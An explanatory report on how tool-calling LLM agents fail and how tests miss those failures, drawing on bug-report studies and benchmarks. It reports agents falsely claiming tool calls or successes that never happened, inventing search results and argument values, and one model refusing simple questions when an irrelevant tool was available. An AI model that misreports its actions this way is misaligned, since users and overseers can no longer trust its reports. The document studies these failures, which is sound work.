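# Testing LLM agents that call tools: how far tests reveal gaps between expected and actual behaviour

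## What happens when an agent calls a tool, and what do developers assume about it?

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text, so it cannot look up an order or send money by itself. An LLM agent is a program that gets around this limit by having an LLM choose actions step by step, usually by calling tools. A tool is a function or outside service that the agent can call, such as a database, a web search or a payment system. OpenAI's developer guide, *Function calling*, lists fetching the weather and issuing refunds for lost orders among the things a tool might do.

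Developers who build an agent that calls tools assume that each tool works as described, that the model will call it correctly, and that the agent will report the result accurately. A mismatch is a difference between what the developer assumes about tool use and what the model, the tool or the code between them does. Some mismatches crash the program, and developers find those within minutes. In others, the agent confirms that the task is done but leaves a wrong entry in a database. Developers write tests to catch both kinds before customers do, and how well the tests work depends on what can go wrong inside a single call.

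### One call from start to finish

Suppose a customer writes to a shop's support agent that the mug in order 1182 arrived broken and asks for a 25-dollar refund. The developers have given the agent a tool, `refund_order(order_id, amount)`. The `amount` is in cents, but nobody documented this.

Before the model produces anything, the developers' code places the tool's definition in front of it, along with the customer's message. The definition contains a tool description, which is natural-language text about what the tool does and how to call it. It also contains a tool schema, the machine-readable list of the tool's parameters, their types and their allowed values. The shop's definition looks like this:

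```json
{
  "name": "refund_order",
  "description": "Refund a customer's order by the given amount.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": {"type": "string", "description": "Order number"},
      "amount": {"type": "number", "description": "Amount"}
    },
    "required": ["order_id", "amount"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model never receives the code behind a developer's own tool, only the schema and whatever results come back. The developer therefore assumes that the schema is accurate and complete enough for the model to work from. OpenAI suggests an "intern test" to check whether a person could use the function correctly with only what the model was given. For example, if the schema lists an "amount" without a unit, an intern would need to ask whether it meant dollars or cents.

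The model then writes a structured call, but does not run the tool itself. In the format that Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes, the call holds an identifier, the tool's name and the input values. For the mug, the input values are order 1182 and an amount of 25. Developers assume that the model picks a suitable tool and fills in values that the tool will interpret as the model intended. Model providers can guarantee part of this. OpenAI's "strict mode" makes calls adhere to the schema, so a call could not contain the word "twenty-five" in place of a number. But the schema requires only a number, so it accepts 25 whatever unit the model intended. The unit is stated in the tool's description or the parameter's name, if it is stated at all.

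The harness is the ordinary code around the model that reads its output, runs the tools and returns their results. It runs in a loop: as long as the model's response ends in a request for a tool, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. Developers assume that the harness passes the values on unchanged, attaches each result to the right call and distinguishes a finished run from one that broke off. In Anthropic's version, the loop also exits when the response hits its length limit or the model refuses, and the application has to handle those cases separately.

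When the tool runs, the developer expects it to work as described and to make any failure visible as a failure. The shop's tool sends 25 to the payment service, which refunds 25 cents and returns "success" because 25 cents is a valid refund. If the tool instead took dollars and the agent sent 2500, the refund would exceed the price of the mug, and a routine range check might well stop it.

Finally, the model reads the word "success" and tells the customer that the 25 dollars are on their way. The developer assumes that this message is true. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes what an agent says from the actual outcome. In its example, an agent may say that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. In the shop's case, a refund does exist, but it is for 25 cents instead of 25 dollars.

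In *A Taxonomy of Failures in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, Winston and Just identified six root causes by analysing the failures of two published tool-using systems and surveying the literature. The model can select the wrong tool or invent one, build the input incorrectly, misread the output, or write a call that the harness cannot parse. The tool set can also lack a function that the task needs, or a tool can contain a bug. The mug example is a case of incorrect input, which Winston and Just say often results from missing or incorrect documentation. Adding the missing word to the description would make more sense than retraining the model.

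### When somebody else wrote the tool

The shop's agent developers could ask the people who built the tool about it, but agent developers often can't. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard by which servers offer tools to agents. The harness requests a server's list of tools, receives a name, a description and an input schema for each, and later sends back a call with the chosen name and arguments. The project's release post for the July 2026 version, Model Context Protocol (2026), reports close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) describes MCP as the industry standard for connecting agents to applications. Anthropic originated the protocol and is hardly neutral, but the download figures make the claim believable.

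The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardises the form of the exchange, but most of the assumptions above remain. The specification's chapter on tools, *Tools* (2026), allows a server's list of tools to change over time, so the description a developer tested against in March may differ from the one the model reads in June. A schema for the tool's output is optional. The specification defines two kinds of error, and the 25-cent refund triggers neither. Protocol errors occur when, for instance, a call names an unknown tool. Execution errors cover problems such as a date in the past, and the harness should pass them to the model so that it can correct itself and retry.

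### Does this happen outside invented shops?

The unit convention in the example is ordinary. Stripe, a large payment company, expects every amount in the currency's smallest unit, so a charge of 10 US dollars is entered as 1000. If a developer wraps such a service in a tool and forgets to mention the convention, the tool will have the same flaw as `refund_order`.

*ReflectPO* (2026), a paper on training agents to recover from errors, records a case of currency confusion. The user wanted a budget limit worth 20,000 Chinese yuan. The agent set the limit to 20,000 in a tool that expected US dollars, then found the error in its next round of reasoning and changed the figure to 2,857.14. The converted sum was already in the conversation as the result of another tool call. The shop's agent had no such help, because nothing in the mug conversation indicates that the amount is in cents.

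*MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of agents that use changing MCP servers, has a category called "semantic parameter error" for calls with the right tool and format but the wrong values. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026), which simulates office workflows, reports the same pattern as a recurring failure across its tasks. In one form of it, the agent links a help article to a support ticket but marks it as a suggested solution instead of the applied one. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* describes a milder case from the company's own product. The model's web searches were all valid calls, but it kept needlessly adding "2025" to them, which skewed the results until the developers improved the tool's description.

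A stricter schema may not prevent errors like the one with the mug. In *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, Sigdel and Baral (2026) gave a model the same tools with free-form documentation, with a formal schema, and with a schema plus structured error messages. The schemas reduced interface misuse but not semantic misuse. This evidence is thin, because the study was a pilot with one small local model that completed none of its tasks under any condition.

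Developers can still put some of the meaning in the schema. Renaming the parameter to `amount_cents` would probably have kept the customer from losing money. OpenAI also advises developers not to make the model fill in values that their code already has. For a full refund, the shop's code could read the price from the order, so the model wouldn't have to supply an amount.

### Four tests that pass

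The shop's developers have tests. A unit test exercises one piece of code by itself, and an integration test checks that several pieces work together. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes an end-to-end test as one that runs the complete flow from the user's input through every layer to the final outcome.

Smaller tests usually need a mock, a stand-in for a model or tool that returns prepared answers. With a mock, a test can run every time a programmer saves a file without issuing real refunds, and the mock gives the same answer each time. Every test also needs an oracle, which is a way to judge whether the observed behaviour was correct. The oracle may be a line of code that compares two numbers, a second language model, or a person who reads the results.

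| The shop's test | What runs | What the oracle checks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit test of the tool | `refund_order` with an amount of 2500 | The tool requests a refund of 25.00 dollars | Pass |
| Unit test of the harness | The harness, with a mock model | The tool receives the values that the mock model wrote | Pass |
| Integration test | The real model and harness, with a mock tool that returns "success" | One call, for order 1182, amount 25 | Pass |
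| End-to-end test | Everything, with the payment service in test mode | A refund with the status "processed" exists, and the reply mentions 25 dollars | Pass |

The programmer who wrote the tool's unit test knew that the tool takes amounts in cents, but the one who wrote the integration test assumed dollars. The integration test therefore expects the same wrong value that the agent sends. The mock doesn't expose the mistake because it returns "success" for any input. If a better model guessed the unit correctly and sent 2500, the integration test would fail, and someone would waste time changing a correct call.

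Published examples have the same weakness. To show how graders work, Anthropic sketches a test for a refund agent that requires a call with an amount of at most 100, with no unit given, and a refund marked as processed. The shop's faulty call would meet both conditions, while a correct call in cents would exceed the limit.

The end-to-end test would have exposed the fault if it had also compared the amount of money moved with the amount the customer asked for. That check is easy to write, but somebody has to think of it, and a developer who wonders whether the amount is in cents has probably already corrected the description.

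A trace is the record of one run, with its messages, tool calls, arguments and results. Huo and colleagues argue that testing should build on traces, since many failures show up only there. That is true of an agent that skips a step or calls the wrong tool. But the mug's trace contains a request for 25 dollars, a call with 25, a "success" and a friendly confirmation, which looks wrong only to a reader who already knows the tool's unit.

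### Why the same test can pass on Monday and fail on Tuesday

An ordinary software test runs a program on a fixed input and compares the output with the expected one. This works because the program gives the same output every time. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so its output can vary between runs. *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that this variation can persist even when developers turn the randomness settings down. In an example from Anthropic, an agent asked whether to bring an umbrella might call a weather tool, answer from general knowledge or ask which city the user is in.

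A test can therefore pass in one run and fail in the next even though the system has not changed. Suppose the shop's agent sends 25 in most runs and 2500 in a few, and occasionally asks whether the customer would prefer a replacement mug. An oracle that requires one exact call rejects the harmless question, but one loose enough to accept it may also miss real faults. Repeating each test helps to measure the variation, but it takes time and money and does not correct a wrong oracle.

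The model behind an agent can also change. Hasan and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional smart-home assistant. At launch, when a user says it is too dark to read, the assistant switches on the lights. Weeks later, after an unannounced update to the model, it sometimes offers to switch on a lamp and waits for an answer. Both replies are reasonable in conversation, but only the first response includes turning on a light. The developer's tests expect fixed strings, so they cannot detect this change.

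### Testing and benchmarking

Testing is meant to catch that drift. It checks whether a particular system does what its makers intend, and whether it still does so after a change. Benchmarking measures how capable a model is on a standard set of tasks. The two often share machinery, and people mix up the words, but the desired results differ. Anthropic recommends that capability tests start with a low pass rate, to leave room for improvement. Regression tests, which check that old abilities still work, should pass nearly every time, so a drop in their score means something has broken.

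A good benchmark score can also depend on a narrow definition of success. Gorilla, one of the two systems that Winston and Just studied, writes calls to machine-learning tools, and its makers counted an answer as correct if the chosen tool existed and belonged to the right field. Winston and Just tried the example code from 30 answers that met this standard. None of it ran without repairs, and only 4 of the 30 did what the user had asked. They add that this was to be expected, since Gorilla's training focused on the tool call, not the code around it. A developer who took the score to mean that the code would work would be assuming something the benchmark didn't test.

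## Which tool faults do developers of agents report?

Four of Winston and Just's six root causes are model errors. In 2026, several groups of researchers studied developers' bug reports rather than research systems. Most open-source projects keep their code on GitHub, where anyone can report a problem by opening an "issue", and the discussion often continues until somebody finds the cause. In many of these reports, the fault occurs before the model produces any output.

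The reports include both loud and silent failures. A loud failure stops the program or displays an error. A silent failure produces a plausible but wrong result without warning, as when the shop's agent refunded 25 cents. A test that runs the faulty code will usually fail if the failure is loud, but it will pass if the failure is silent, unless the test's oracle can distinguish the right result from a wrong one.

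### Faults in MCP servers

Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh (*Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software*, 2026) studied servers written in Python. They searched GitHub for projects that offer tools through MCP, kept 279 that had some following and were more than tutorials, and collected their closed issues. A language model picked out the bug reports, which the researchers narrowed to 407 issues about MCP itself. Two of the researchers read all 407 and labelled each fault by the part of the system where it arose. They could not confirm the fault or its cause in 24 cases, and some issues contained two faults, so there are 419 labels in total.

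The largest group, with 31.74% of the labels, is server/tool configuration, which covers how a server defines its tools, runs them and connects them to outside services. Server/host configuration follows with 28.64%. The host is the application that contains the agent, and typical faults are a wrong file path or connection settings that differ between host and server. Another 27.45% concern the environment the server runs in, such as a missing software package or a server that fails only on Windows. The rest are documentation faults and ordinary programming mistakes.

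Within the tool group, 63 labels concern the calls themselves. In 14 of these, a tool received inputs that did not fit its declared schema. In five, the tool logged an operation as successful although it had no effect, so the fault is silent almost by definition. The language model accounts for only 17 of the 419 labels, but this is weak evidence about how often models err, because the researchers set out to study faults in the servers' code.

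Three months later, Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers*, included servers in any programming language. They began with 473 actively maintained repositories from two public catalogues. To get rich material, they kept the 200 with the most fault reports, and 177 of these had reports that used MCP-specific terms. From those 177 repositories, they gathered 833 discussion threads about faults that arise while a server is running.

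Tool faults are again the largest group, with 192 of the 833 threads (23.0%). Data and schema faults follow with 147 (17.6%), for example when a server's output doesn't match the format it declared. Another 143 (17.2%) concern state and configuration, for example when a server accepts a setting and then ignores it.

Owotogbe and colleagues distinguish between running a tool and delivering its result. The server can return an incomplete result after the tool has finished its work, or report success when the tool has failed. A search can also fail without an error. In Basic Memory, a server that stores notes in text files, a request with a hyphen in the address found the matching notes, but the same request with an underscore returned an empty result. An agent that receives an empty result is likely to tell its user that no such notes exist.

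The researchers also invited about 1,200 developers of MCP servers to take a survey, and 55 responded. Of these, 73% had met faults in running a tool and 67% in delivering its result. According to the paper's abstract, the average respondent had experienced 20 of the 27 subcategories of fault, but the detailed results show an average of 44%, or about 12. The abstract probably mixes two counts, since 20 is 44% of the questionnaire's original 45 items, which the researchers later merged into 27.

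### How developers repaired the servers

In a follow-up study, *Repairing Model Context Protocol Software*, Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh (2026) looked for the code changes that resolved the 407 issues from their taxonomy. They verified fixes for 221 issues and could describe 197 of those fixes as one specific repair. The other 24 were too sprawling to describe this way, with a median of more than 1,700 changed lines. Because both studies use the same issues, the repairs add detail to the taxonomy but do not independently confirm it.

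| Type of repair | Repairs | Share of 197 |
|---|---|---|
| Startup and environment | 44 | 22.3% |
| Tool execution | 32 | 16.2% |
| Tool schema and discovery | 29 | 14.7% |
| Documentation | 28 | 14.2% |
| Six smaller groups | 64 | 32.5% |

The most common single repair, with 15 cases, was correcting a tool's signature, which is the set of parameters it declares. In some of these cases, developers added a missing definition for the items in a list. Some documentation repairs fixed more than wording. In one, a published example configuration file contained malformed JSON, so anyone who copied it would have had a broken setup.

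Most repairs were small, with a median of 59 lines changed in two files. The median time from report to fix was about 50 hours. Repairs to schemas and tool discovery were larger, with a median of 77 lines in three files. One likely reason is that the schema, the code that registers the tool and the function behind it may all have to change together. A developer who changes only one of them can create a new mismatch.

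The researchers also built 60 repair tasks from a separate set of bug reports. Each task has a hidden check that fails on the faulty version and passes on the developers' fixed version. One task concerns the server of Semgrep, a program that scans code for problems. When a scan failed without writing an error message, the server tried to decode the missing message and reported that a "NoneType" object has no attribute "decode", which didn't show that the scan itself had failed.

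A repair agent with tools for inspecting MCP servers solved 34 of the 60 tasks on its first attempt and 41 within three attempts. A simpler agent with the same model solved 18 on its first attempt and 26 within three. The MCP tools may not account for the whole difference, because the first agent could also submit up to eight versions per attempt to the hidden check and read the output. Both agents used GPT-5.4-mini, a small and cheap model, so agents with a stronger model might solve more tasks.

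### Bugs that need a particular response from the model

The MCP studies concentrate on server code. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies the agent that connects to the server. An "agent-reactive" bug appears only when the model responds in a certain way and the harness handles that response badly, so a developer who inspects only the model or only the harness may find nothing wrong.

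The researchers took issues from four open-source projects. Codex and Gemini CLI are coding agents from OpenAI and Google that run in a terminal, while LangChain and CrewAI are frameworks for building agents. Of 32,373 issues, 3,037 described bugs that involved a call to the model and had enough discussion to analyse. Two of the researchers each spent about 150 hours reading and labelling, and 255 of the 3,037 issues (8.4%) qualified as agent-reactive.

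Silent errors are the most common symptom, accounting for 108 of the 255 bugs. The others are 71 crashes, 34 cases where the user sees an error message instead of a normal reply, 33 loops in which the agent keeps repeating an action, and nine hangs. Chen and colleagues also sorted the bugs by what the model had done, and the table gives the totals across the four projects.

| What the model did | Bugs | Silent | Developers merged a fix to the harness |
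|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored the task's instructions | 67 | 54 | 11 |
| Called a real tool with arguments that the tool or harness could not handle | 62 | 9 | 22 |
| Wrote a message in a format that the harness did not expect | 49 | 19 | 18 |
| Took a valid action that the harness could not complete or recover from | 23 | 1 | 2 |
| Claimed something that was not true | 20 | 18 | 1 |
| Returned an empty response | 12 | 3 | 1 |
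| Built up more text than its context could hold | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Used a tool or parameter name that did not exist | 11 | 0 | 5 |

A run can fail even though no single step looks broken, as in CrewAI issue 3843. A user asked for one record from Elasticsearch, a search database, and the agent retrieved ten thousand. The harness appended all of them to the conversation, as it does with any tool result. The next request to the model was longer than its context window, the most text it can take in at once, and the agent crashed. Someone had assumed that a request for one record would return one record, or that every result would fit.

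Shortening a model's input when it gets too long can prevent an error but cause the agent to fail without reporting one. In Codex issue 5957, an agent had edited several files of a Java project when its history became too long. The harness replaced the history with a short summary that left out the edits. The agent then drew up a new plan, as if it had just started, and waited for the user. No error appeared, and the user had to compare the conversation with the files to see what had happened.

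In CrewAI issue 668, the model called a tool for asking another agent a question but omitted the required `coworker` argument. The harness set the argument to `None`, Python's empty value, and ran the tool anyway. The tool treated the empty value as text and failed, and the user received only a Python error saying that a "NoneType" object has no attribute "startswith". A check before the call could have returned an error naming the missing argument, so that the model could try again.

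Sometimes the model's argument is valid but the harness mishandles it. In a Gemini CLI issue, the model wrote a message for Git, which records changes to code, and put some words between backticks. The harness passed the message through the command shell, which interpreted those words as a command and dropped them. The model had followed the schema, so a stricter schema would have helped only if it banned backticks.

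An agent can also report a tool call that never took place. One CrewAI agent with a web search tool returned what looked like search results without ever running the tool. In Codex issue 6562, the agent said it had started an application, opened the browser's developer tools, cleared the network log and inspected a request. The user had not given it access to those tools, and the harness had no record of the calls. Here the trace would expose the failure at once, because an oracle need only compare the actions the agent claims with the recorded calls.

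Whether a failure is obvious depends partly on the harness. When the model supplied unexpected arguments, LangChain usually let the Python error propagate, and 11 of its 12 cases were crashes. Gemini CLI often returned the error to the model for another attempt, and 13 of its 29 cases became loops. CrewAI showed the raw error as the tool's output in 5 of its 7 cases. The same mistake may therefore look different when a developer moves an agent from one framework to another.

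Developers fixed loud bugs in the harness more often than silent ones. They merged a harness fix for 22 of the 62 bugs with unexpected arguments but for only one of the 20 with false claims. Some silent bugs may have no good fix in the harness. When a user proposed that Codex check whether a file had changed before overwriting it, an OpenAI developer replied that the team had tried this and that the problem "needs to be addressed at the model level".

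### Why the shares cannot be pooled

Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, drew 385 faults from 13,602 closed issues and merged code changes in 40 Python projects for building or running agents. They sorted the faults into 34 types. The largest group, infrastructure and reliability, has 155 faults, 72 of them in software packages and installation. Only 11 of the 385 faults concern tool calling.

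| Study | What the researchers counted | Total | Share closest to "tool faults" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taraghi and colleagues, taxonomy | Fault labels on closed issues in Python MCP servers | 419 | 32% (server/tool configuration) |
| Owotogbe and colleagues | Threads about faults in running MCP servers | 833 | 23% (tool faults) |
| Chen and colleagues | Bugs that need a particular model response | 255 | 29% (unexpected arguments or invented names) |
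| Shah and colleagues | Faults anywhere in an agent project | 385 | 16% (tools and integration), or 3% for tool calls alone |

An average of these shares would have no clear meaning, because the researchers counted different kinds of errors. Owotogbe and colleagues excluded 489 threads about build and environment errors. Taraghi and colleagues included such errors, and 86 of their labels concern the server's environment or deployment. Without those 86, their 133 tool faults would make up 40% of the total instead of 32%.

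The samples also overlap. Basic Memory and Amazon's collection of MCP servers appear in both MCP taxonomies, and CrewAI appears in both studies of agents, so a pooled total would count some projects twice. Shah and colleagues sampled at random within each type of project, while Owotogbe and colleagues chose the projects with the most fault reports and warn that their counts do not estimate how common each fault is.

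Shares also vary widely within a single study. In the sample of Chen and colleagues, silent errors make up 56 of the 82 Codex bugs (68%) but only five of the 47 LangChain bugs (11%). Adding or dropping one coding agent could change the overall share considerably.

### Silent failures are harder to report

People can report only the failures they notice. A server that does not start is hard to miss, and the error message can go straight into the report, but a user who receives invented search results may believe them. The 108 silent errors that Chen and colleagues found are the ones that somebody caught, usually by checking the agent's account against files or logs, and the number that went unnoticed is unknown.

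The researchers' own filters probably remove more silent failures than loud ones. Taraghi and colleagues discarded 309 bug reports because the projects had closed them as stale, duplicate or impossible to reproduce. This is normal practice and keeps out mistaken reports. But a silent failure can be hard to reproduce because it may depend on a long conversation, the state of the user's files and one unlucky response from the model.

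Surveys suggest that the gap is real, though they don't measure it. Taraghi and colleagues asked developers which faults they had met and received 41 valid responses. Of those who answered the question, 67% had met faults in handling a tool's response, more than for any other fault. Such faults account for only 18 of the 419 labels in the issues. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because one counts people who have ever met a fault and the other counts reports. Some response faults are also easy to notice, such as an oversized result that stalls the agent. Even so, it is odd that the fault most widely recognised by developers ranks so low among the issues.

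Similarly, nearly all the categories of symptoms that Shah and colleagues recorded are errors or exceptions of some kind. "Agent behaviour anomalies", which probably include many of the silent failures, make up 24 of the 352 symptoms they tabulated, or 7%. When the researchers asked 145 practitioners what the taxonomy lacked, some mentioned semantic failures, in which the software runs but the meaning is wrong.

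For someone writing tests, how a fault shows itself matters more than its share of the faults in any one study. Missing packages, wrong paths and invented tool names usually produce an error, so a test only has to create the situation that triggers it. That still takes some thought. For example, a mock database that always returns one tidy record would never trigger the crash in CrewAI issue 3843.

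Tests also need an oracle to detect ignored instructions, false claims, empty search results and reported successes that had no effect. The test must compare the database, the files or the record of calls with what the user asked for. The shop's refund error needs the same check, and it would be unlikely to appear in any of these studies, because a customer who receives 25 cents complains to the shop, which corrects the payment and may never open an issue on GitHub.

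## How often do models skip, misuse or ignore tools that work?

Researchers can estimate how often models misuse tools by giving many models the same tasks and tools that work as designed, so that any mismatch between expected and actual behaviour comes from the model. Bug reports cannot show this rate because nobody reports successful calls.

An agent can fail in four ways even when its tools work. The shop's agent could skip a necessary order lookup and tell a customer, without checking, that a parcel has shipped. It could make an unnecessary call, such as searching the order database to explain what the word "refund" means. It could call the right tool with a wrong argument, as it did in the mug example. And it could look up an order, receive the correct delivery date and then give the customer a different one.

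A benchmark that scores only the final answer cannot distinguish these failures. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) points out that an invented result and an honest report that a tool failed get the same score if neither contains the right answer.

### A trap for models that guess

*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) uses 1,000 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate to tell the failures apart. Each task is single-turn, with one request and one final answer. In 250 control tasks, the model has tools but should answer without them. The other 750 require a tool, and a mock version of the tool returns a value that contradicts what the model would probably guess.

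Suppose a user asks for a company's price-to-earnings ratio, which was around 30 in the model's training data. If the mock tool also returns 30, a model that answers 30 could have read the result or guessed. If the mock returns 47, an answer of 47 almost certainly came from the tool, and an answer of 30 did not. When the model answers 30, the trace shows whether it ignored the result or never called the tool.

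The system prompt tells the model when to use a tool and when to answer directly. A rule-based program and two language models each label the trace, and the majority decides. The program looks for the expected value, so it can miss a faithful paraphrase. The two language models jointly overruled it in 8.4% of judgments. The table shows six of the 19 models.

| Model | Used the tool and its result | Skipped the tool | Ignored the result | Added invented details | Called a tool on control tasks |
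|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.3% | 11.8% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 15.6% | 4.4% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 79.1% | 14.2% | 5.5% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.0% | 18.6% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.6% | 24.2% | 11.2% | 2.0% | 77.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.3% | 20.6% | 30.4% | 1.6% | 98.4% |

On tasks that required a tool, every model except Llama-3.1-8B failed most often by skipping it. When newer models called the tool, they usually used the result, though less reliably in finance. With the two Llama models excluded, the median model ignored the result in 12.2% of finance traps and 0.7% of cybersecurity traps. These two figures come from the rule-based program alone, and the three raters agreed least on finance, so part of the gap may come from the labelling.

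Two small models, glm-4-9b and mistral-7b, never completed a clean call, but some of their answers cited a tool by name and gave plausible values. Soni left both out of the ranking, partly because the code that reads mistral-7b's output may have lost some of its calls.

A high score means that a model relies on its tools, which is appropriate only if the tools are reliable. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) describes agents that flag a corrupted result as doubtful and then pass it on anyway, a problem covered in a later section.

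### Which calls does a model need?

Soni decided in advance which tasks require a tool. That makes sense for looking up a stock price, which no model can work out by itself, but less sense for arithmetic, because only some models can reliably multiply 504 by 61 without a calculator.

In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) therefore defined the need for a tool separately for each model. They asked each model every question ten times without tools, with some randomness in its output, and counted a tool as needed if any of the ten answers was wrong. They then offered the model a calculator or a search tool and recorded whether it made a call. They counted a mismatch if the model didn't make a needed call or made an unneeded one.

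The questions were 4,000 arithmetic problems and the 817 factual questions of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

| Model | Arithmetic: needed a call, made none | Arithmetic: called without need | Arithmetic: total mismatch | TruthfulQA: total mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5% | 38.2% | 41.7% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 14.5% | 12.0% | 26.5% | 41.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.1% | 8.4% | 38.5% | 30.8% |
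| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.0% | 15.0% | 54.0% | 32.8% |

Most of Qwen3-8B's mismatches on arithmetic are needless uses of a calculator, which take time but seldom spoil an answer, so the mismatch rates are not error rates. Llama-3.2-3B more often skipped the tool on problems it sometimes gets wrong without one, which is worse. The definition of needing a tool is also strict, since a model that solves a problem nine times out of ten without one still counts as needing it. With 15 runs instead of five, the average share of arithmetic problems that counted as requiring a tool rose from 26% to 35%.

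Cheng and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the models. They trained one probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to predict whether the model needed a tool, and another to predict whether it would call one. In the two models whose errors they traced, the first probe was usually right even when the model's action was wrong. They conclude that models often fail to call a tool even when their activations indicate that they need one.

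The probe could be picking up the length of the problem rather than what the model knows, since long sums are harder than short ones. Even so, when the researchers forced or blocked calls according to the first probe, Qwen3-8B's mismatch on new arithmetic problems fell from 41.6% to 9.4%. This method requires access to the model's activations, which developers who rent a model from a provider usually lack. Stricter prompts are less precise. According to *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026), they make a model more or less inclined to call tools in general, without singling out the decisions that were wrong.

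### What larger models list and what they do

All four of those models are small. In *From Knowing to Acting*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2026) tested 18 larger ones, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V4, on 1,076 tasks. They measured "knowing" by asking each model to list the tools a task required without running any, and "acting" by letting the model work normally and recording its calls. Each score is the number of tools that appear in both the model's set and the correct set, divided by the number that appear in either. When a task requires no tools, a model scores 1 if it picks none and 0 otherwise.

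On the 310 tasks that required tools throughout, every model scored above 96% for listing the right tools, but scores for calling them ranged from 56% to 97%. Reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, closed most of this gap for Qwen3-235B. The share of tasks in which it listed the right tools but then called the wrong ones, or none, fell from 43.9% without reasoning to 4.3% with it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the drop was smaller, from 10.3% to 6.1%. DeepSeek-R1 also reasons before answering, yet it failed this way in 45.5% of tasks.

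Another 398 tasks required no tools, and reasoning did not help the models avoid calling them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided tools in 23% of these tasks without reasoning and in 14% with it. Newer models were not always better either. GPT-5 avoided tools in 59% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 in 33%. Qwen3-max got 96% of the tasks right but avoided tools in only 19%, so checking only its final answers would have missed nearly all the needless calls.

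Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no needless calls in ToolFailBench. The two results can both be correct. Soni's prompt told the model when to answer directly, while Li and colleagues built their tasks around tools for jobs a model can do itself, such as translation. A developer who supplies a translation tool may want the agent to use it. Llama-3.1-8B's results vary just as much. It called a tool on 98% of Soni's control tasks but used the calculator on only 14% of the arithmetic problems it could reliably solve alone. Soni treats constant calling as a trait of the Llama-3.1 family, but it seems to depend heavily on the prompt and the tools. Developers therefore can't expect a rate from a published ranking to hold for their own agents.

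An unnecessary tool can make a model less accurate even if the model never calls it. Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (*When Tools Get in the Way*, 2026) asked six models 500 simple questions, such as which planet is closest to the Sun. Without tools, the models answered 98.2% correctly. When the researchers added a tool from the same field that could not answer the question, such as a lookup for current astronomical data, accuracy fell to 63.5%.

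Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's accuracy dropped from 99.4% to 23.4% when an irrelevant tool was available, although it called the tool in only 7.8% of cases. It correctly identified an anemometer when it had no tools, but with a weather tool available it said it could only provide weather information. Grok 4.1 Fast still answered every question correctly. A one-sentence instruction about the tool's scope raised Flash-Lite's accuracy to 64.4%. Flash-Lite would score highly on a test that checks only whether a model avoids calling an irrelevant tool, even when it refused to answer the question.

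### Wrong arguments

A model that chooses the right tool can still get the arguments wrong. *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains* (Xiong, Huang and colleagues, 2025) sorts argument failures into five kinds. A model can omit information, add restrictions that the user did not ask for, invent a parameter name, break the documented format, or supply a valid value that doesn't fit the task. In one of the paper's examples, the user asks about Australia and the model sets the region to "US", which the tool accepts.

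To find out what causes these failures, the researchers collected 600 correct runs for each of four models and altered the inputs in 15 ways. Six changed the tool's documentation, four the user's request and five the results that tools returned. They treated the arguments in the original run as the correct ones. The table shows how often the models supplied values that did not fit the task.

| Alteration | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4o-mini | ToolLLaMA-v2 | Qwen2.5-Plus |
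|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation gives the wrong data type | 46.0% | 49.0% | 37.8% | 14.2% |
| Request lacks its first detail | 58.2% | 51.3% | 55.2% | 41.7% |
| Request contains distracting details | 20.7% | 19.5% | 4.2% | 11.7% |
| Tool result uses a different naming style | 19.0% | 20.2% | 0.7% | 6.8% |

The two GPT models had failure rates close to 20% under most of the milder alterations, even trivial ones such as the change in naming style in the last row. The main results include no rerun with unaltered inputs, so much of that 20% may be ordinary variation between identical runs, which a later section discusses. The effects of a wrong data type and a missing detail are too large for such variation to explain. The rate of invented parameter names stayed below 4% under every alteration, so the researchers attributed these errors to the models themselves.

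A model that follows false documentation counts as failing here, even though it did what the developer told it to do. Developers therefore have reason to check the documentation before blaming the model. By contrast, when a detail was missing, the models could have asked for it, but they often made up a value and ran the tool.

All four models are now old. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers, reports substantial progress in single-turn tool use since 2023, but still lists wrong calls and wrong arguments among six recurring groups of failures.

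### Missing details and missing tools

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 17 newer models ask or refuse when they should not go ahead. Its benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks. In the first task of each pair, the agent has everything it needs. The second task is the same except for one change, such as a missing detail or tool, that makes it wrong to proceed. A model passes the pair only if it acts in the first task and refuses or asks in the second, so a model that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

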